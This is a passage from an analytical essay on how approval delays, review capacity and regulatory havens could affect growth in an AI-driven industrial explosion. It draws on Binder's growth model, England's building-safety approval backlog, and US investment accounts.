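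Forethought makes a bolder claim in its summary of a podcast interview with Binder, giving annual doubling as his result "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". In *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), where Binder explains the calculation, he allows for expensive robots, poorer ores, construction time and consumption, but makes no separate allowance for regulation. The summary probably means that the data already include the cost of regulation. American factories followed many safety and environmental rules in 2017, and their spending on equipment and supplies included the cost of compliance.

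Delays are harder to see in such data. Binder assumes an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment, and he cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days to build, as current best practice. That count excludes the approvals that came before construction. For TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, the construction permit alone took two years. Binder's figures are therefore decent evidence that growth could survive the expense of today's rules, but they don't show whether it could survive the delays.

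### Zones without the usual rules

Governments could also keep their rules but exempt the robots from them. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, AI systems overtake human researchers while factories, power plants and laws are still much as they are today. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, suggests in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that special economic zones for AI could help the physical economy catch up. A government would hand over some land, perhaps a stretch of desert, and let AI systems fill it with factories "without worrying about the normal human regulations".

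Alexander admits this wouldn't work for everything. At first the AI systems might have to use existing car factories, probably around Detroit, with human workers in an ordinary city. A small zone could cover a few blocks there, but he sees the zones mainly as the next stage. He is also sceptical of the speed his co-authors expect. They start from the American conversion to war production in the 1940s, which took about three years, and suppose superintelligent AI could do something similar in one.

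The argument for a zone in an empty desert is good, because many safety rules protect workers, neighbours and customers, and few of them would be nearby. It is less convincing for hazards that spread, such as radioactive material from a damaged reactor, which can cross the zone's boundary. The zone's products can also leave it, and an aeroplane built there would still need a type certificate before it could carry passengers in the rest of the country.

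Alexander doesn't specify which rules a zone would suspend. The AI Now Institute's *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* describes a more modest zone that AI companies and US states are promoting to speed up data centres. The institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says companies in such zones get tax breaks in return for investment, while local people have little control and rarely benefit. Tax breaks and faster building permits would help someone build a robot factory quickly, but neither changes what a manufacturer has to prove about a new aircraft or reactor.

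AI might also make waivers less necessary. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that cheap AI lawyers would help companies deal with paperwork, while AI advisers would help officials, politicians and voters adjust the rules. This would probably shorten the months that engineers and reviewers spend writing and reading safety reports, but it would do little to speed up flight tests or long trials of materials.

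### Pressure from rival states

A government could change its rules out of fear of another country, even after its own industry had failed to persuade it. In *AI 2027*, Americans who disapprove of the leading AI company come to outnumber those who approve by 35 percentage points, and its competitors ask for immediate regulation to slow it down. The President refuses, and the White House concludes that it must keep developing more capable AI or lose to China. It offers the public job training and unemployment insurance, draws up plans to take over the weaker companies' data centres, and shows little interest in an arms control treaty. This is fiction, so it is evidence of what experienced forecasters find plausible rather than of how governments behave.

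Alexander argues this more explicitly on Astral Codex Ten. He considers a case where China is also close to superintelligence, and GDP would grow by 50% a year with full automation but by 25% with a half-hearted effort. He thinks that delaying by more than about a year would then be "slow-motion national suicide". At those rates, if two countries started level, the faster one would be 20% larger after a year and about two and a half times as large after five. A country could probably survive the one-year gap. A five-year delay, the lower end of the FAA's range for certifying a new aircraft type, would be much more dangerous if it applied to the whole economy.

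Binder expects an even larger gap, because in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, including of weapons. Fear of such a gap would give governments a reason to speed up approval of whatever their industry and armed forces needed most, but much less reason to speed up approval of a passenger aircraft.

Even a frightened government needs time to change the law. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that election cycles of four or five years would be absurdly slow in an economic explosion, as if a British prime minister elected in 1800 were still in office today. He was explaining why people might want slower growth, but this slowness is also a problem for his prediction that pressure would remove restrictions. An economy that doubled every year would grow sixteenfold in one American presidential term. If the legislature took most of that term to rewrite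 a certification law, the old law would apply during the most important years.

Shulman also thinks rivals might agree to slow down. He regards military fear as the strongest pressure for speed, so an agreement between the great powers that reduced that fear could have a large effect. However, his example of a more cautious pace is an economy that doubles every year instead of every month, which is still as fast as the start of the robot-factory stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

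The *AI 2027* team has since argued for much greater restraint. In an episode of the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, two of its members present Plan A, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that people who say America must gut its safety regulation to compete with China, for example, should have to explain where that policy leads. He and his colleagues evidently expect the pressure to be strong, but don't think giving in to it is inevitable or wise.

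### Production in other countries

Shulman's main answer to regulation is the regulatory haven, a jurisdiction that allows new construction or hardware sooner or with fewer requirements than others. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he agrees that building restrictions can be very costly, and says they have raised housing prices in New York and San Francisco to several times the cost of construction. But China and Dubai have built whole cities quickly. If the United States forbade the construction that an automated economy needed, and the United Arab Emirates could multiply its income a hundredfold by allowing it, he thinks the Emirates would go ahead and that their success would encourage stricter countries to change their rules.

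Compound growth makes going around certification more plausible for AI-driven industry than it was for nuclear power. Suppose a haven starts with 1% of world output and doubles every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. The haven would overtake the rest of the world in about seven years. French reactors could not have had a similar effect, because cheap electricity in France didn't produce more reactors elsewhere.

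Shulman adds that most of the Earth's natural resources lie in international waters. For sunlight at least, this is slightly exaggerated, because the high seas, beyond the zones where coastal states control resources, cover a little under half of the planet. A floating factory there would normally remain subject to the law of the country that registered it, so its owners would still need a haven, though the haven would not need much land.

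Havens can be large. Binder argues that if one US state banned the robots, the build-out would move to a neighboring state, and that if the United States gave them up, China would gain a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries refused the robots, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether they could achieve industrial dominance even if they lost the race to advanced AI.

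A small haven would have to import its first robots, chips and machine tools, and the countries that make them could refuse to sell. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips. Erdil and Besiroglu examine one historical case to see whether such restrictions last. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export key machinery. Citing a 1977 study by the historian David Jeremy, they report that people frequently smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints, and that by the 1840s the policy looked futile. Samuel Slater, who had learned cotton spinning in an English mill, left for America in 1789 and rebuilt the machinery in Rhode Island largely from memory. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on machinery exports in 1843.

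Britain's experience is reasonable evidence that one country cannot keep a profitable technology from all the others, but it provides little evidence about whether a country can control what people use within its own borders. Britain was trying to prevent the use of its machines in places where it had no inspectors and where local governments welcomed them. A certifying authority has power over the place of use. For example, nobody could secretly bring a power reactor into Texas and connect it to the grid.

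British law on early motor vehicles is a closer comparison. From 1865 it limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour, and for years it required someone to walk ahead of them. Parliament did not raise the limit to a more useful speed until 1896, when French and German companies were already selling cars. Both sides could cite this history, because the safety rule lasted three decades in Britain despite its large economic costs, while the technology developed elsewhere.

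The bans on exports lasted for about 60 years. Erdil and Besiroglu know of no compelling evidence that regulation could have greatly weakened, rather than delayed, the growth effects of such technologies. That distinction made sense when industrialisation took generations. If output could double every year, even a short delay would determine which countries led.

### Whether governments would permit it

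Vasco Grilo raised the main objection to this kind of argument when he reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Calculating how fast machines could reproduce does not establish whether voters, courts and regulators would let them.

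This criticism of the calculation is fair but a little hard on Binder, who treats permission as a separate question. He writes that regulation will "undoubtedly slow deployment" and argues only that nobody could stop deployment everywhere, because "someone would say yes". That seems likely if any country could build an automated economy, as he believes. It is less certain if a newcomer needs chips and machine tools that only a few countries make, since those countries could decide for everyone else. Binder doesn't estimate how long it would take for a country with enough industry to agree, or how fast the countries that kept their rules would grow.

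The whole country would also share the benefits of a faster approval, but the official who signs the certificate would take the blame for a crash. Enormous gains would defeat regulation only if they could influence such decisions, for example through a president who overrules the officials, a legislature that rewrites their instructions, or a foreign competitor that makes their caution look foolish. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that anyone who infers from building restrictions in rich cities that states would forgo a new industrial revolution has to "meet a higher burden". He has a point, but his own side has to show that the gains would influence decisions in these ways within a few doublings of the economy.

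History offers limited help, because, as Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge, few if any technologies have ever promised to raise output tenfold. Evidence about smaller and more ordinary cases can still narrow the disagreement, which comes down to these points of fact:

- whether a certification delay of several years keeps growth low or merely postpones it, and whether regulators could handle many more applications at once
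- how much of the economy's output and investment needs approval before use
- whether robots, factories or their energy supply depend on anything that needs such approval and has no good substitute
- whether product certification takes longer than getting permission to build on a particular site
- how quickly governments have waived certification rules in wars, emergencies and races with other countries
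- whether other countries really approve new hardware sooner, and whether they have the industry to make use of it
- how much manufacturers can improve their products by modifying designs that already have approval
- whether accidents would tighten the rules faster than the prospect of growth loosened them

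## How a fixed delay and a limited number of reviewers affect growth

A five-year approval process could permanently slow an economy's growth or leave the growth rate almost unchanged, depending mainly on what has to wait. Finished machines awaiting approval are idle capital that could have been making more machines, whereas a design under review ties up little except its engineers. Binder's model of an automated economy omits certification but includes the time needed to build and install things, which slows growth in much the same way.

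### Binder's self-reproduction rate

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work and all its output went into expanding production. He calls this the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it. It is the rate at which existing factories, machines and infrastructure can produce more of themselves.

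The calculation divides each industry's output into three parts. Other industries use up one part, as when steel goes into a machine. Another part replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest can become new equipment and buildings. In symbols, x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists the output of every industry, g is the growth rate, and A, D and B give the inputs, replacements and capital stock that each dollar of output requires.

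The growth rate is easy to calculate for an economy with a single all-purpose good. Suppose a dollar of yearly output requires 56 cents of capital and uses up 50 cents of inputs and 5 cents of replacements. That leaves 45 cents for new capital, and 45 divided by 56 gives a growth rate of about 0.8 a year. Binder does this calculation for 398 American industries at once, looking for the highest rate at which they can all grow together and the mix of industries that allows it.

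The capital in his data comes to about $34 trillion, including some $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities. With free labour, the economy would grow at 0.61 a year at today's working hours, or 0.85 if every plant ran around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance. Paying for computing and for robots at $30,000 each lowers the higher rate to 0.79, at which the economy would double every ten and a half months if there were no delays.

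Binder treats a delay as a need for extra capital. Materials that go into a factory building today become useful only after the lag, when the economy is larger by a factor of e^(g × lag). The builders have to provide for that larger economy, so the cost of structures in the model rises by the same factor. Faster growth raises this cost, which in turn slows growth, so he repeats the calculation until the growth rate and the cost are consistent. Measured capital costs already include waiting at ordinary interest rates, which adds about 10% for a two-year lag at 5% interest. He does not correct for this, so the model slightly overstates the cost of delay.

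| Lag for structures | Growth rate, no lag for equipment | Doubling time | Growth rate, six-month lag for equipment | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 0.64 | 1.1 years |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 1.0 years | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.60 | 1.2 years | 0.54 | 1.3 years |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 0.46 | 1.5 years |

A two-year lag for structures alone cuts the growth rate by nearly 40%. That is almost as much damage as making robots and computing ten times more expensive, which lowers the rate to 0.46. (Binder later wrote that a tenfold cost increase would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to square with his own figures.)

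The lag in this table is the average time that materials are tied up before a plant starts operating. Builders add materials gradually, so the average piece waits for only about half the construction time, and a six-month project counts as a three-month lag. A year of certification after construction adds a full year to the lag, because all the materials are already in place.

A delay before construction starts ties up much less capital than one after completion, because developers have bought few materials yet. Developers who can foresee demand can also apply early. If construction doubled every year and permits took two years, they would have to apply for four times as many sites as they were currently starting to build. That would take a lot of paperwork but leave little capital idle. Delaying a completed reactor's operating licence by a year therefore harms growth far more than delaying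 its construction permit by a year.

The rates in the table also apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, with far more machinery and construction than the United States has now. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition to that mix, during which delay matters more. If the economy reinvests most of its output, the first doubling of electricity production takes 2.4 years with no delay, 4.1 years if all new capital waits six months, and 5.6 years if it waits a year. Each year of waiting thus adds about three years to the first doubling. A likely reason is that the waits come one after another, since a power plant needs machinery from factories that also had to wait for their own machinery.

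Binder finds it hard to see the first doubling taking much longer than seven years without "very long construction lags" or very low savings. A certification delay of several years would be such a lag if it applied to most new capital.

### Delays longer than two years

Binder's table covers delays of up to two years, but certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine. A simpler formula can cover longer delays, though it is only an illustration and doesn't come from Binder or any other published model.

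Take an economy that makes one good, reinvests all of it, and would grow at a rate r without delay. To produce Y a year it needs capital of Y/r, so to grow at a rate g it must add gY/r of capital every year. Now suppose that a share s of all capital has to wait T years between production and use, and that a factory can't run without it. The rest of the capital, 1 − s, is ready at once and takes (1 − s) × gY/r of this year's output. The part that waits has to be made T years ahead, for an economy that will be e^(gT) times larger, so it takes s × e^(gT) × gY/r. Together they use up everything the economy makes:

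Y = (gY/r) × [(1 − s) + s·e^(gT)]

Rearranging this gives the growth rate:

g = r / [(1 − s) + s·e^(gT)]

Since g appears on both sides of the equation, we can solve for it by trying values until the two sides match. With r = 0.8, s = 1 and T = 1, a guess of 0.49 makes e^(gT) equal to 1.63, and 0.8 divided by 1.63 is 0.49. The next table uses r = 0.8, which gives a doubling time of 0.9 years without delay.

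| Share of capital that waits | 1-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.49 (doubles in 1.4 years) | 0.24 (2.9 years) | 0.16 (4.3 years) |
| 10% | 0.72 (1.0 years) | 0.44 (1.6 years) | 0.29 (2.4 years) |
| 1% | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.64 (1.1 years) | 0.44 (1.6 years) |

Growth stays far above its historical rate even with a fixed delay. If every new machine and building stood idle for ten years before use, the economy would still double in a little over four years, compared with 23 years at 3% growth. A five-year delay pushes growth below 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, if it applies to all capital, but not if it applies to only a tenth of it.

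In the bottom row, only 1% of capital waits five years, yet growth still falls by a fifth. At that growth rate, the economy becomes 25 times larger during the wait, so it has to build 25 times as much of the delayed capital as it can use today.

This result assumes that nothing can replace the slow item. With a perfect substitute, growth would return to 0.8. The formula also ignores depreciation, which makes it too optimistic, because replacements for worn-out machines would have to wait too. The formula comes fairly close to Binder's full model where the two overlap. About 49% of the capital in his data is structures, and for a two-year wait on that share the formula gives a growth rate of 0.46, compared with his 0.49.

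Better machines don't raise growth much when the approval delay is long compared with the doubling time. With a five-year delay on all capital, AI that made factories twice as productive, doubling r from 0.8 to 1.6, would raise the growth rate only from 0.24 to 0.32. If r stayed at 0.8 and the regulator halved the delay to two and a half years, the rate would rise to about 0.34.

Everything turns on s, the share of capital that really has to wait for approval, and the answer differs greatly from product to product.

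### When copies don't have to wait

The formula applies when each machine or building has to wait for approval. Copies of a design that already has a type certificate don't have to wait, so the delay no longer affects the growth rate of the machines.

A fixed approval delay lowers the quality of the products in use without slowing their rate of improvement. Suppose the best designs improve at a continuous rate of 0.3 a year, or about 35%, and approval takes five years. The products in use are then always five years old in design, and their performance is e^(−0.3 × 5), or 22%, of the best available. Over the next five years, both the best designs and the products in use become 4.5 times better. The delay matters much less at today's slower rate of progress. If designs improved by 3% a year, a five-year wait would leave products in use at 86% of the best available performance.

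For machines that make machines, though, a late design can have a lasting effect. Davidson and Hadshar point out in a paper for Forethought that, leaving aside limits on resources, the robot population grows at a constant rate while robot technology stays the same. Better designs can raise that rate. For example, an approved robot factory might copy itself in a year, while a new design could do it in six months. If engineers can use the new design immediately, they get ten doublings in five years, a 1,024-fold increase. If they have to wait five years for approval, they get five doublings, a 32-fold increase. After approval, the delayed economy grows as fast as the other one would have, but it stays 32 times smaller. The delay is more than a postponement if a rival has already had the new design for five years.

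A certification delay lowers the rate of improvement when engineers need experience with one generation before they can design the next. Suppose each generation takes a year to design and performs 35% better than the last. If engineers can keep designing new generations while older ones are under review, performance has a continuous growth rate of 0.3 a year. If they can't begin until the previous generation has been approved and entered service, each cycle takes six years and the rate drops to 0.05. Performance then doubles every 14 years instead of every 2.3.

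Self-driving cars come close to this pattern, since each expansion depended on what developers had learned from the previous round of driving. Wear, corrosion and maintenance problems also tend to show up only in service. But engineers can learn a lot from prototypes before approval, and a company can have several generations under review at the same time. If half of the progress needed no operating experience, designs would still improve by about 0.175 a year. A design delay therefore lowers the long-run rate of progress in proportion to how much engineers can learn only from approved products. Nobody has measured how much that is for the machines an industrial explosion would use.

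### When applications outnumber reviewers

So far the delay has been fixed, as if the regulator could handle any number of applications in the same time. Its review capacity, the number of approvals it can complete in a year, may instead stay constant while applications double. Suppose it can complete ten reviews a year:

| Year | Applications | Reviews | Backlog at year's end | Time to clear it |
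|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 1 year |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 4 years |
| 4 | 80 | 10 | 110 | 11 years |

Each review takes as long in the fourth year as it did in the first, but the wait has grown from nothing to 11 years. If applications doubled once more, the wait would be 26 years.

A capacity limit therefore slows growth much more than a fixed delay does. With a fixed delay, growth still compounds, only more slowly. With a limit of ten approvals a year, the number of approved projects rises by at most ten a year. Adding ten is a 25% increase when there are 40 projects and a 5% increase when there are 200, so the growth rate keeps falling towards zero.

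Developers can ease this limit by asking for more with each application. One permit might cover a site with 50 factories instead of one, and a design approval might cover any number of copies. Otherwise the regulator has to grow as fast as the industry. The number of qualified human reviewers couldn't double every year for long, because they take years to train. AI could do much of the reading if the law allowed the regulator to rely on it. But AI would also make applications easier to write, so if the regulator hadn't automated its own work, its queue could grow even faster than the industry.

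### What more reviewers can shorten

The time between application and approval includes queueing, document review and physical testing, and extra reviewers affect them very differently.

Queueing is the easiest delay to fix. A backlog grows when applications arrive faster than the regulator completes them, so a small increase in staff can be enough to start shrinking it. A regulator that receives 11 applications a year and completes 10 falls further behind every year. If it could complete 12, it would gradually catch up.

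Adding reviewers speeds up document review less reliably. Specialists can read different chapters of a safety report at the same time, but they have to wait for the applicant to answer their questions. More reviewers won't shorten that wait if, for example, the applicant hasn't finished the fire calculations.

Physical tests hardly respond at all, since extra reviewers can't speed up test flights or the ageing of materials.

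A five-year approval might consist of one year of queueing, two of document review and two of testing. Unlimited reviewers working instantly would eliminate the queue and the review, but the two years of testing would remain. If a tenth of all capital had to wait for approval, the formula above would give a growth rate of 0.44 with the five-year delay, 0.64 with the two-year delay and 0.8 with no delay. Eliminating the queue and the review would therefore recover a little over half of the growth lost to the five-year delay.

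### England's queue for tall buildings

England's Building Safety Regulator, created after the Grenfell Tower fire, is an unusually well-documented example of a regulator with too many applications. Since October 2023, it has had to approve the design of every new "higher-risk building" (mostly blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall) before construction starts. The target for this approval, called Gateway 2, is 12 weeks for a new building and eight for work on an existing one. A further approval, Gateway 3, comes at completion, before residents move in.

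Gateway 2 is mainly a document check, so nearly all of the wait is queueing and review. If extra staff can shorten approvals anywhere, they should be able to here.

Housing Today (2026), a trade magazine, reports that in August 2025 the median approval for a new building took 43 weeks, more than three times the target, and the regulator approved only 39% of the applications it decided. The magazine describes a huge backlog and a failing system of multi-disciplinary teams. The regulator assembled building inspectors, engineers and fire specialists for each case, largely from outside organisations. In August 2025 it began sending new-build applications to an "innovation unit" with its own specialists.

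Waits then fell quickly. FIS (2026), a trade body for interior contractors, reports a median of 22 weeks for the period to 1 August 2026, with 91% of applications approved. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives a median of 20 weeks for the 12 weeks to 1 November, with 95% approved. The 20-week median is less than half that of the year before, but still well over the target.

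On 1 October 2025 the Building Safety Regulator had 152 new-build cases, of which 91 belonged to the old system and 27 to the innovation unit. By 25 February 2026 it had 155, with three in the old system and 123 in the unit, according to its *building control approval application data December 2025 to February 2026* (2026). The total hardly changed, but newer cases had replaced almost all the old ones, which is an improvement for applicants.

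Staffing rose too, but its separate effect is hard to see. The number of people working on applications across all types of building work rose from 296 in the first full week of April 2026 to 377 in the second week of June, then fell to 335 in the last of the 12 weeks covered (Building Safety Regulator, 2026). About two-thirds of the people in that last week came from outside organisations. The extra people were roughly enough to keep up with demand. Over the 12 weeks, the regulator received 705 applications and closed 729, and the number of cases in progress fell only from 1,536 to 1,505.

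The regulator reorganised its teams, hired staff and published clearer guidance within about a year, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The approval rate is also higher partly because it excludes invalid and withdrawn applications, so screening out poor applications early raises it. FIS reported that 300 applications, 47% of those received, were invalid or withdrawn between 11 May and 1 August 2026. Most were for refurbishments.

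Applicants caused some of the delay themselves. NFRC (2026), a roofing contractors' federation, reports that many invalid applications lacked design detail, a proper fire strategy or an account of how the builder would control the work. The Building Safety Regulator finds that well-prepared applications move about 50% faster than poor ones, and that slow answers to its questions can add a lot of time. Since much of the problem is incomplete paperwork, AI could help without any change in the law.

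Clearing a backlog can make waits look worse for a while, because an old case enters the statistics only when someone decides it. NFRC reported that the median wait for applications to fix dangerous existing buildings rose from 36 to 46 weeks in spring 2026. By November the median was 32 weeks, and applications submitted that year were taking 22 to 26 weeks.

Early figures can just as easily make a delay look too short. Construction Management's *Building Safety Regulator reports strong gateway 2 approval numbers* (2026) reported a median of 11 weeks for refurbishments handled in batches under a new process. But that median covered only the 82 cases decided out of 758 sent through the process, and the first cases to finish are bound to be quick ones. In November the median for all refurbishments was still 30 weeks.

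Each week of delay at Gateway 3 could do more harm, because it holds up finished work. The median wait there was 21 weeks in the autumn of 2026, though no new building that had passed Gateway 2 had yet reached it. If factories faced the same wait on top of a six-month construction lag, Binder's table implies that growth would fall from 0.68 to about 0.62. Flats are not part of the production loop, so this estimate only shows what a 21-week wait would do if it applied to industrial buildings.

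The regulator also had a brief surge in applications when developers hurried to apply before a new levy on housebuilding took effect on 1 October 2026. New higher-risk building applications rose from 17 in July to 34 in August and 64 in September, then dropped to six in October. The regulator had expected the surge and prepared for it by sorting applications and rejecting clearly inadequate ones, but it still had 183 new-build cases open at the start of November, up from 138 in late June. It had decided 42 in the previous 12 weeks, and at that pace the open cases amounted to about a year's work, although some applicants will withdraw. The 20-week median mostly covers applications made before the rush. In an industry that doubled every year, applications would take two years to rise as much as they did between July and September, but they would then keep rising.

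## How much output and investment needs approval before use

US products that need a public body's approval before use account for less than 1% of output but roughly 6 to 10% of what businesses spend on equipment and structures. If every building permit counts as an approval, the investment share rises to over 40%. These are rough estimates, because statisticians classify firms by what they make, not by whose approval they need. The regulation data that Coffey and colleagues used can't supply the figure either, because they count binding words rather than approvals.

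### Who has to approve the product

Under public approval, a government body must accept a design before anyone may use it. Civil aircraft, reactors and many medical devices need this approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally asks for clinical evidence on the riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves. It checks that most moderate-risk devices are about as safe and effective as a device already on sale. Many simple devices, such as manual stethoscopes, need no review.

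Private certification is much more common. The product has to meet a standard, but the maker either declares that it does or pays a private laboratory to test it. Most machinery, electronics and American road vehicles reach buyers this way.

Most materials, intermediate goods (parts and supplies that go into other products) and software need no product approval. For example, no official has to approve a steelmaker's steel, although the steelmaker has to follow pollution and workplace rules and its customers may want test results.

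Some products need both private certification and government approval. American carmakers, for example, certify the safety of their own vehicles but need an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before they can sell a new model. The estimate treats vehicles as privately certified, which affects the total more than one might expect.

### Adding up the accounts

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the US national accounts. Most figures in the table come from BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026) and are at annual rates, while the figures for types of equipment cover the whole of 2025. An industry's value added is the value of its output minus the value of what it bought from other industries.

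| Approval | Value added | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | Civil aircraft and medical devices $80–240bn (a guess), nuclear power about $40bn | Aircraft $73bn, medical equipment $67–134bn, reactors very little |
| Maker or private laboratory | Machinery, electronics and vehicles about $1,000bn (a guess) | Non-medical information equipment $492bn, industrial equipment $341bn, vehicles and other equipment $604bn |
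| None for the product | Mining $379bn, non-durable goods $1,375bn, information industries $1,719bn | Software $766bn, research and development $856bn |
| Building permit | Construction $1,344bn | Business structures $887bn, housing $1,185bn |

The output figures for publicly approved hardware are the weakest. BEA's release gives only one total for all makers of durable goods, $1,576 billion, so the range for aircraft and medical devices assumes that they make up 5 to 15% of it. American reactors generate about 780 billion kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $40 billion at five cents each. Together they come to between $120 billion and $280 billion, or 0.4 to 0.9% of GDP. This excludes prescription drugs, which BEA counts as non-durable goods. They also need approval, but they aren't hardware and aren't used to build factories.

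A looser measure that counted every industry using approved hardware would show who would notice a delay, but it would overstate how much output the delay would hold up. Health care and social assistance alone make up 7.7% of GDP, and most hospitals would struggle without FDA-reviewed equipment, but much of that industry is nursing, social work and consultations.

The investment figures are better. BEA's *Private fixed investment in equipment and software* puts spending on aircraft at $72.8 billion in 2025, up from $47.8 billion in 2024. For medical equipment, BEA's *Real private fixed investment in equipment and software* gives $123.7 billion at 2017 prices. Medical equipment prices had risen by 8.6% since 2017, according to BEA, so businesses spent about $134 billion. The low end of the range assumes that half of this equipment needed FDA review, and the high end that all of it did. Reactors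 add very little, because American companies were building hardly any in 2025.

Publicly approved products therefore came to between $140 billion and $207 billion, or 9 to 13% of the $1,644 billion invested in all business equipment, according to BEA's *Gross Private Domestic Investment*. Investment in industrial equipment was much larger, at $341 billion in BEA's *Private fixed investment*, and its makers mostly certify it themselves or use private laboratories.

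BEA has revised its accounts since these figures came out. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth in that quarter at 1.5% and announced an annual revision for 30 September 2026. By October the estimate for that quarter was 2.2%, according to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Revisions usually change shares of investment less than growth rates, and the guesses in the table are a bigger source of error.

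### Whether buildings count

Almost every building needs a permit, but few use a structural system or material that has never been evaluated before. Counting all buildings would therefore mostly measure siting permits, while excluding them all would miss the few that do need a first evaluation, such as tall timber towers.

The next table shows the effect of each choice. Businesses were spending about $2,560 billion a year on equipment and structures together. Structures include power plants, pipelines, oil wells and ordinary buildings. The middle row is based on another guess, that 1 to 5% of spending on structures goes to designs new enough to need evaluation.

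| Treatment of structures | Investment needing approval | Share of business equipment and structures |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | $140–207bn | 5–8% |
| Count only novel designs | $149–251bn | 6–10% |
| Count all of them | $1,027–1,094bn | 40–43% |

Adding housing to both the numerator and the denominator in the last row would raise the share to about 60%. The middle row is the best estimate for product certification, since it includes new kinds of building but leaves out ordinary permits.

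Counting vehicles as publicly approved would change the result most. Businesses spend around $290 billion a year on transport equipment other than aircraft, most of it cars and trucks. If the emissions certificate counted as a public approval, the 6 to 10% would rise to about 17 to 21%. However, carmakers get these certificates routinely, so this would add a lot of investment that faces little delay.

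Aircraft orders also swing from year to year. Spending on aircraft rose by half between 2024 and 2025, which alone added about one percentage point to the share. A wave of reactor building would raise the share further, as would a law that required public approval of robots before use. The calculation excludes software and research because they aren't physical. Including them would cut the share by about 40%.

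Even the lower estimates overstate how much investment is awaiting approval at any one time. The 6 to 10% includes all investment in products that needed approval at some point, so a new delay would immediately hold up a smaller share. Most of the aircraft that airlines bought in 2025, for example, were copies of designs that had received type certificates years earlier.

An industrial explosion would also change the mix of investment. Almost all of the publicly approved investment in these figures is in aircraft and medical equipment, and robot factories need little of either. An economy that mostly built machines, mines and factories might therefore put much less than 6% of its investment into products that need public approval, unless it relied on nuclear power or governments extended the approval requirement to its machines.

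### Why the investment share matters more

Consumers bought 68% of US output in the third quarter of 2025, and private investment took 17%. Investment matters more for growth because it makes next year's output larger. If a country starts with 100 machines and the number doubles every year, it has 3,200 after five years. If a rule takes away five of the original 100 but none later, it has 3,040. If the rule had instead kept five scanners out of hospitals, patients would have lost the use of them, but the country would still have 3,200 machines.

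The investment share would be much higher than 17% in an economy that reinvested most of its output. By the earlier formula for fixed delays, a five-year wait for a tenth of that investment would nearly halve the growth rate if nothing could replace the products that had to wait.

The economy can keep growing when regulators block a major product if replacements exist. American spending on aircraft fell from $56 billion in 2018 to $29 billion in 2019, the year the FAA grounded the 737-8, and the grounding probably explains much of the fall. Yet total business investment in equipment still grew by 1% after inflation, and GDP grew by 2.6%. Airlines could keep older aircraft flying, and Boeing kept building jets it couldn't deliver, which counted towards GDP as inventory.

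Electricity has no such replacement. Utilities produce only 1.5% of GDP, and if they supplied 1% less, the loss to the economy might be around 0.015%. An industry's share of GDP is a reasonable guide to its importance when losses are small, but a bad one when they are large, because a factory with no power makes nothing, however little it spent on electricity. A part that accounted for 0.1% of investment could stop growth in the same way if every robot needed it, a regulator had to approve each new supplier, and engineers couldn't design around it.

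Coffey and colleagues point out that rules can also increase investment by requiring safety equipment. The accounts record equipment bought only to meet these rules in the same way as a machine tool, although it may not add to the factory's output. Investment shares are therefore only a rough guide to how fast production can expand.

### Where AI investment goes now

Most spending in the current AI boom goes to hardware that needs no public approval. Businesses were buying computers at an annual rate of about $386 billion in early 2026, up from $223 billion a year earlier. The $223 billion is BEA's total for information equipment minus its line for everything except computers, and the $386 billion applies the 73.3% rise that BEA reported. The 2026 rate is nearly twice what businesses spent on aircraft and medical equipment together in 2025.

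Not all of those computers run AI. Spending on the wider category, which also includes software and communications equipment, reached an annual rate of $1,562 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up $251 billion from a year earlier, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*. Computers account for about two-thirds of that increase.

At 73% annual growth, spending on computers doubles in about 15 months. This is close to the pace that forecasters of an industrial explosion expect for machines in general, and American companies reached it under the existing rules. But this is only modest evidence that the rules would allow an industrial explosion. The figures are in current dollars, so higher prices may explain part of the rise, and they measure annual purchases, which can grow much faster than the stock of machines. Many of the chips also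 come from abroad, so how quickly they can be supplied depends on other countries' factories and permits.

The boom continued in the third quarter of 2026, when investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, investment in software at 9.6%, and business investment as a whole at 12.7% (Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). BEA later raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter to 4.3%, partly because businesses had invested more in AI infrastructure and software than it first thought (Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

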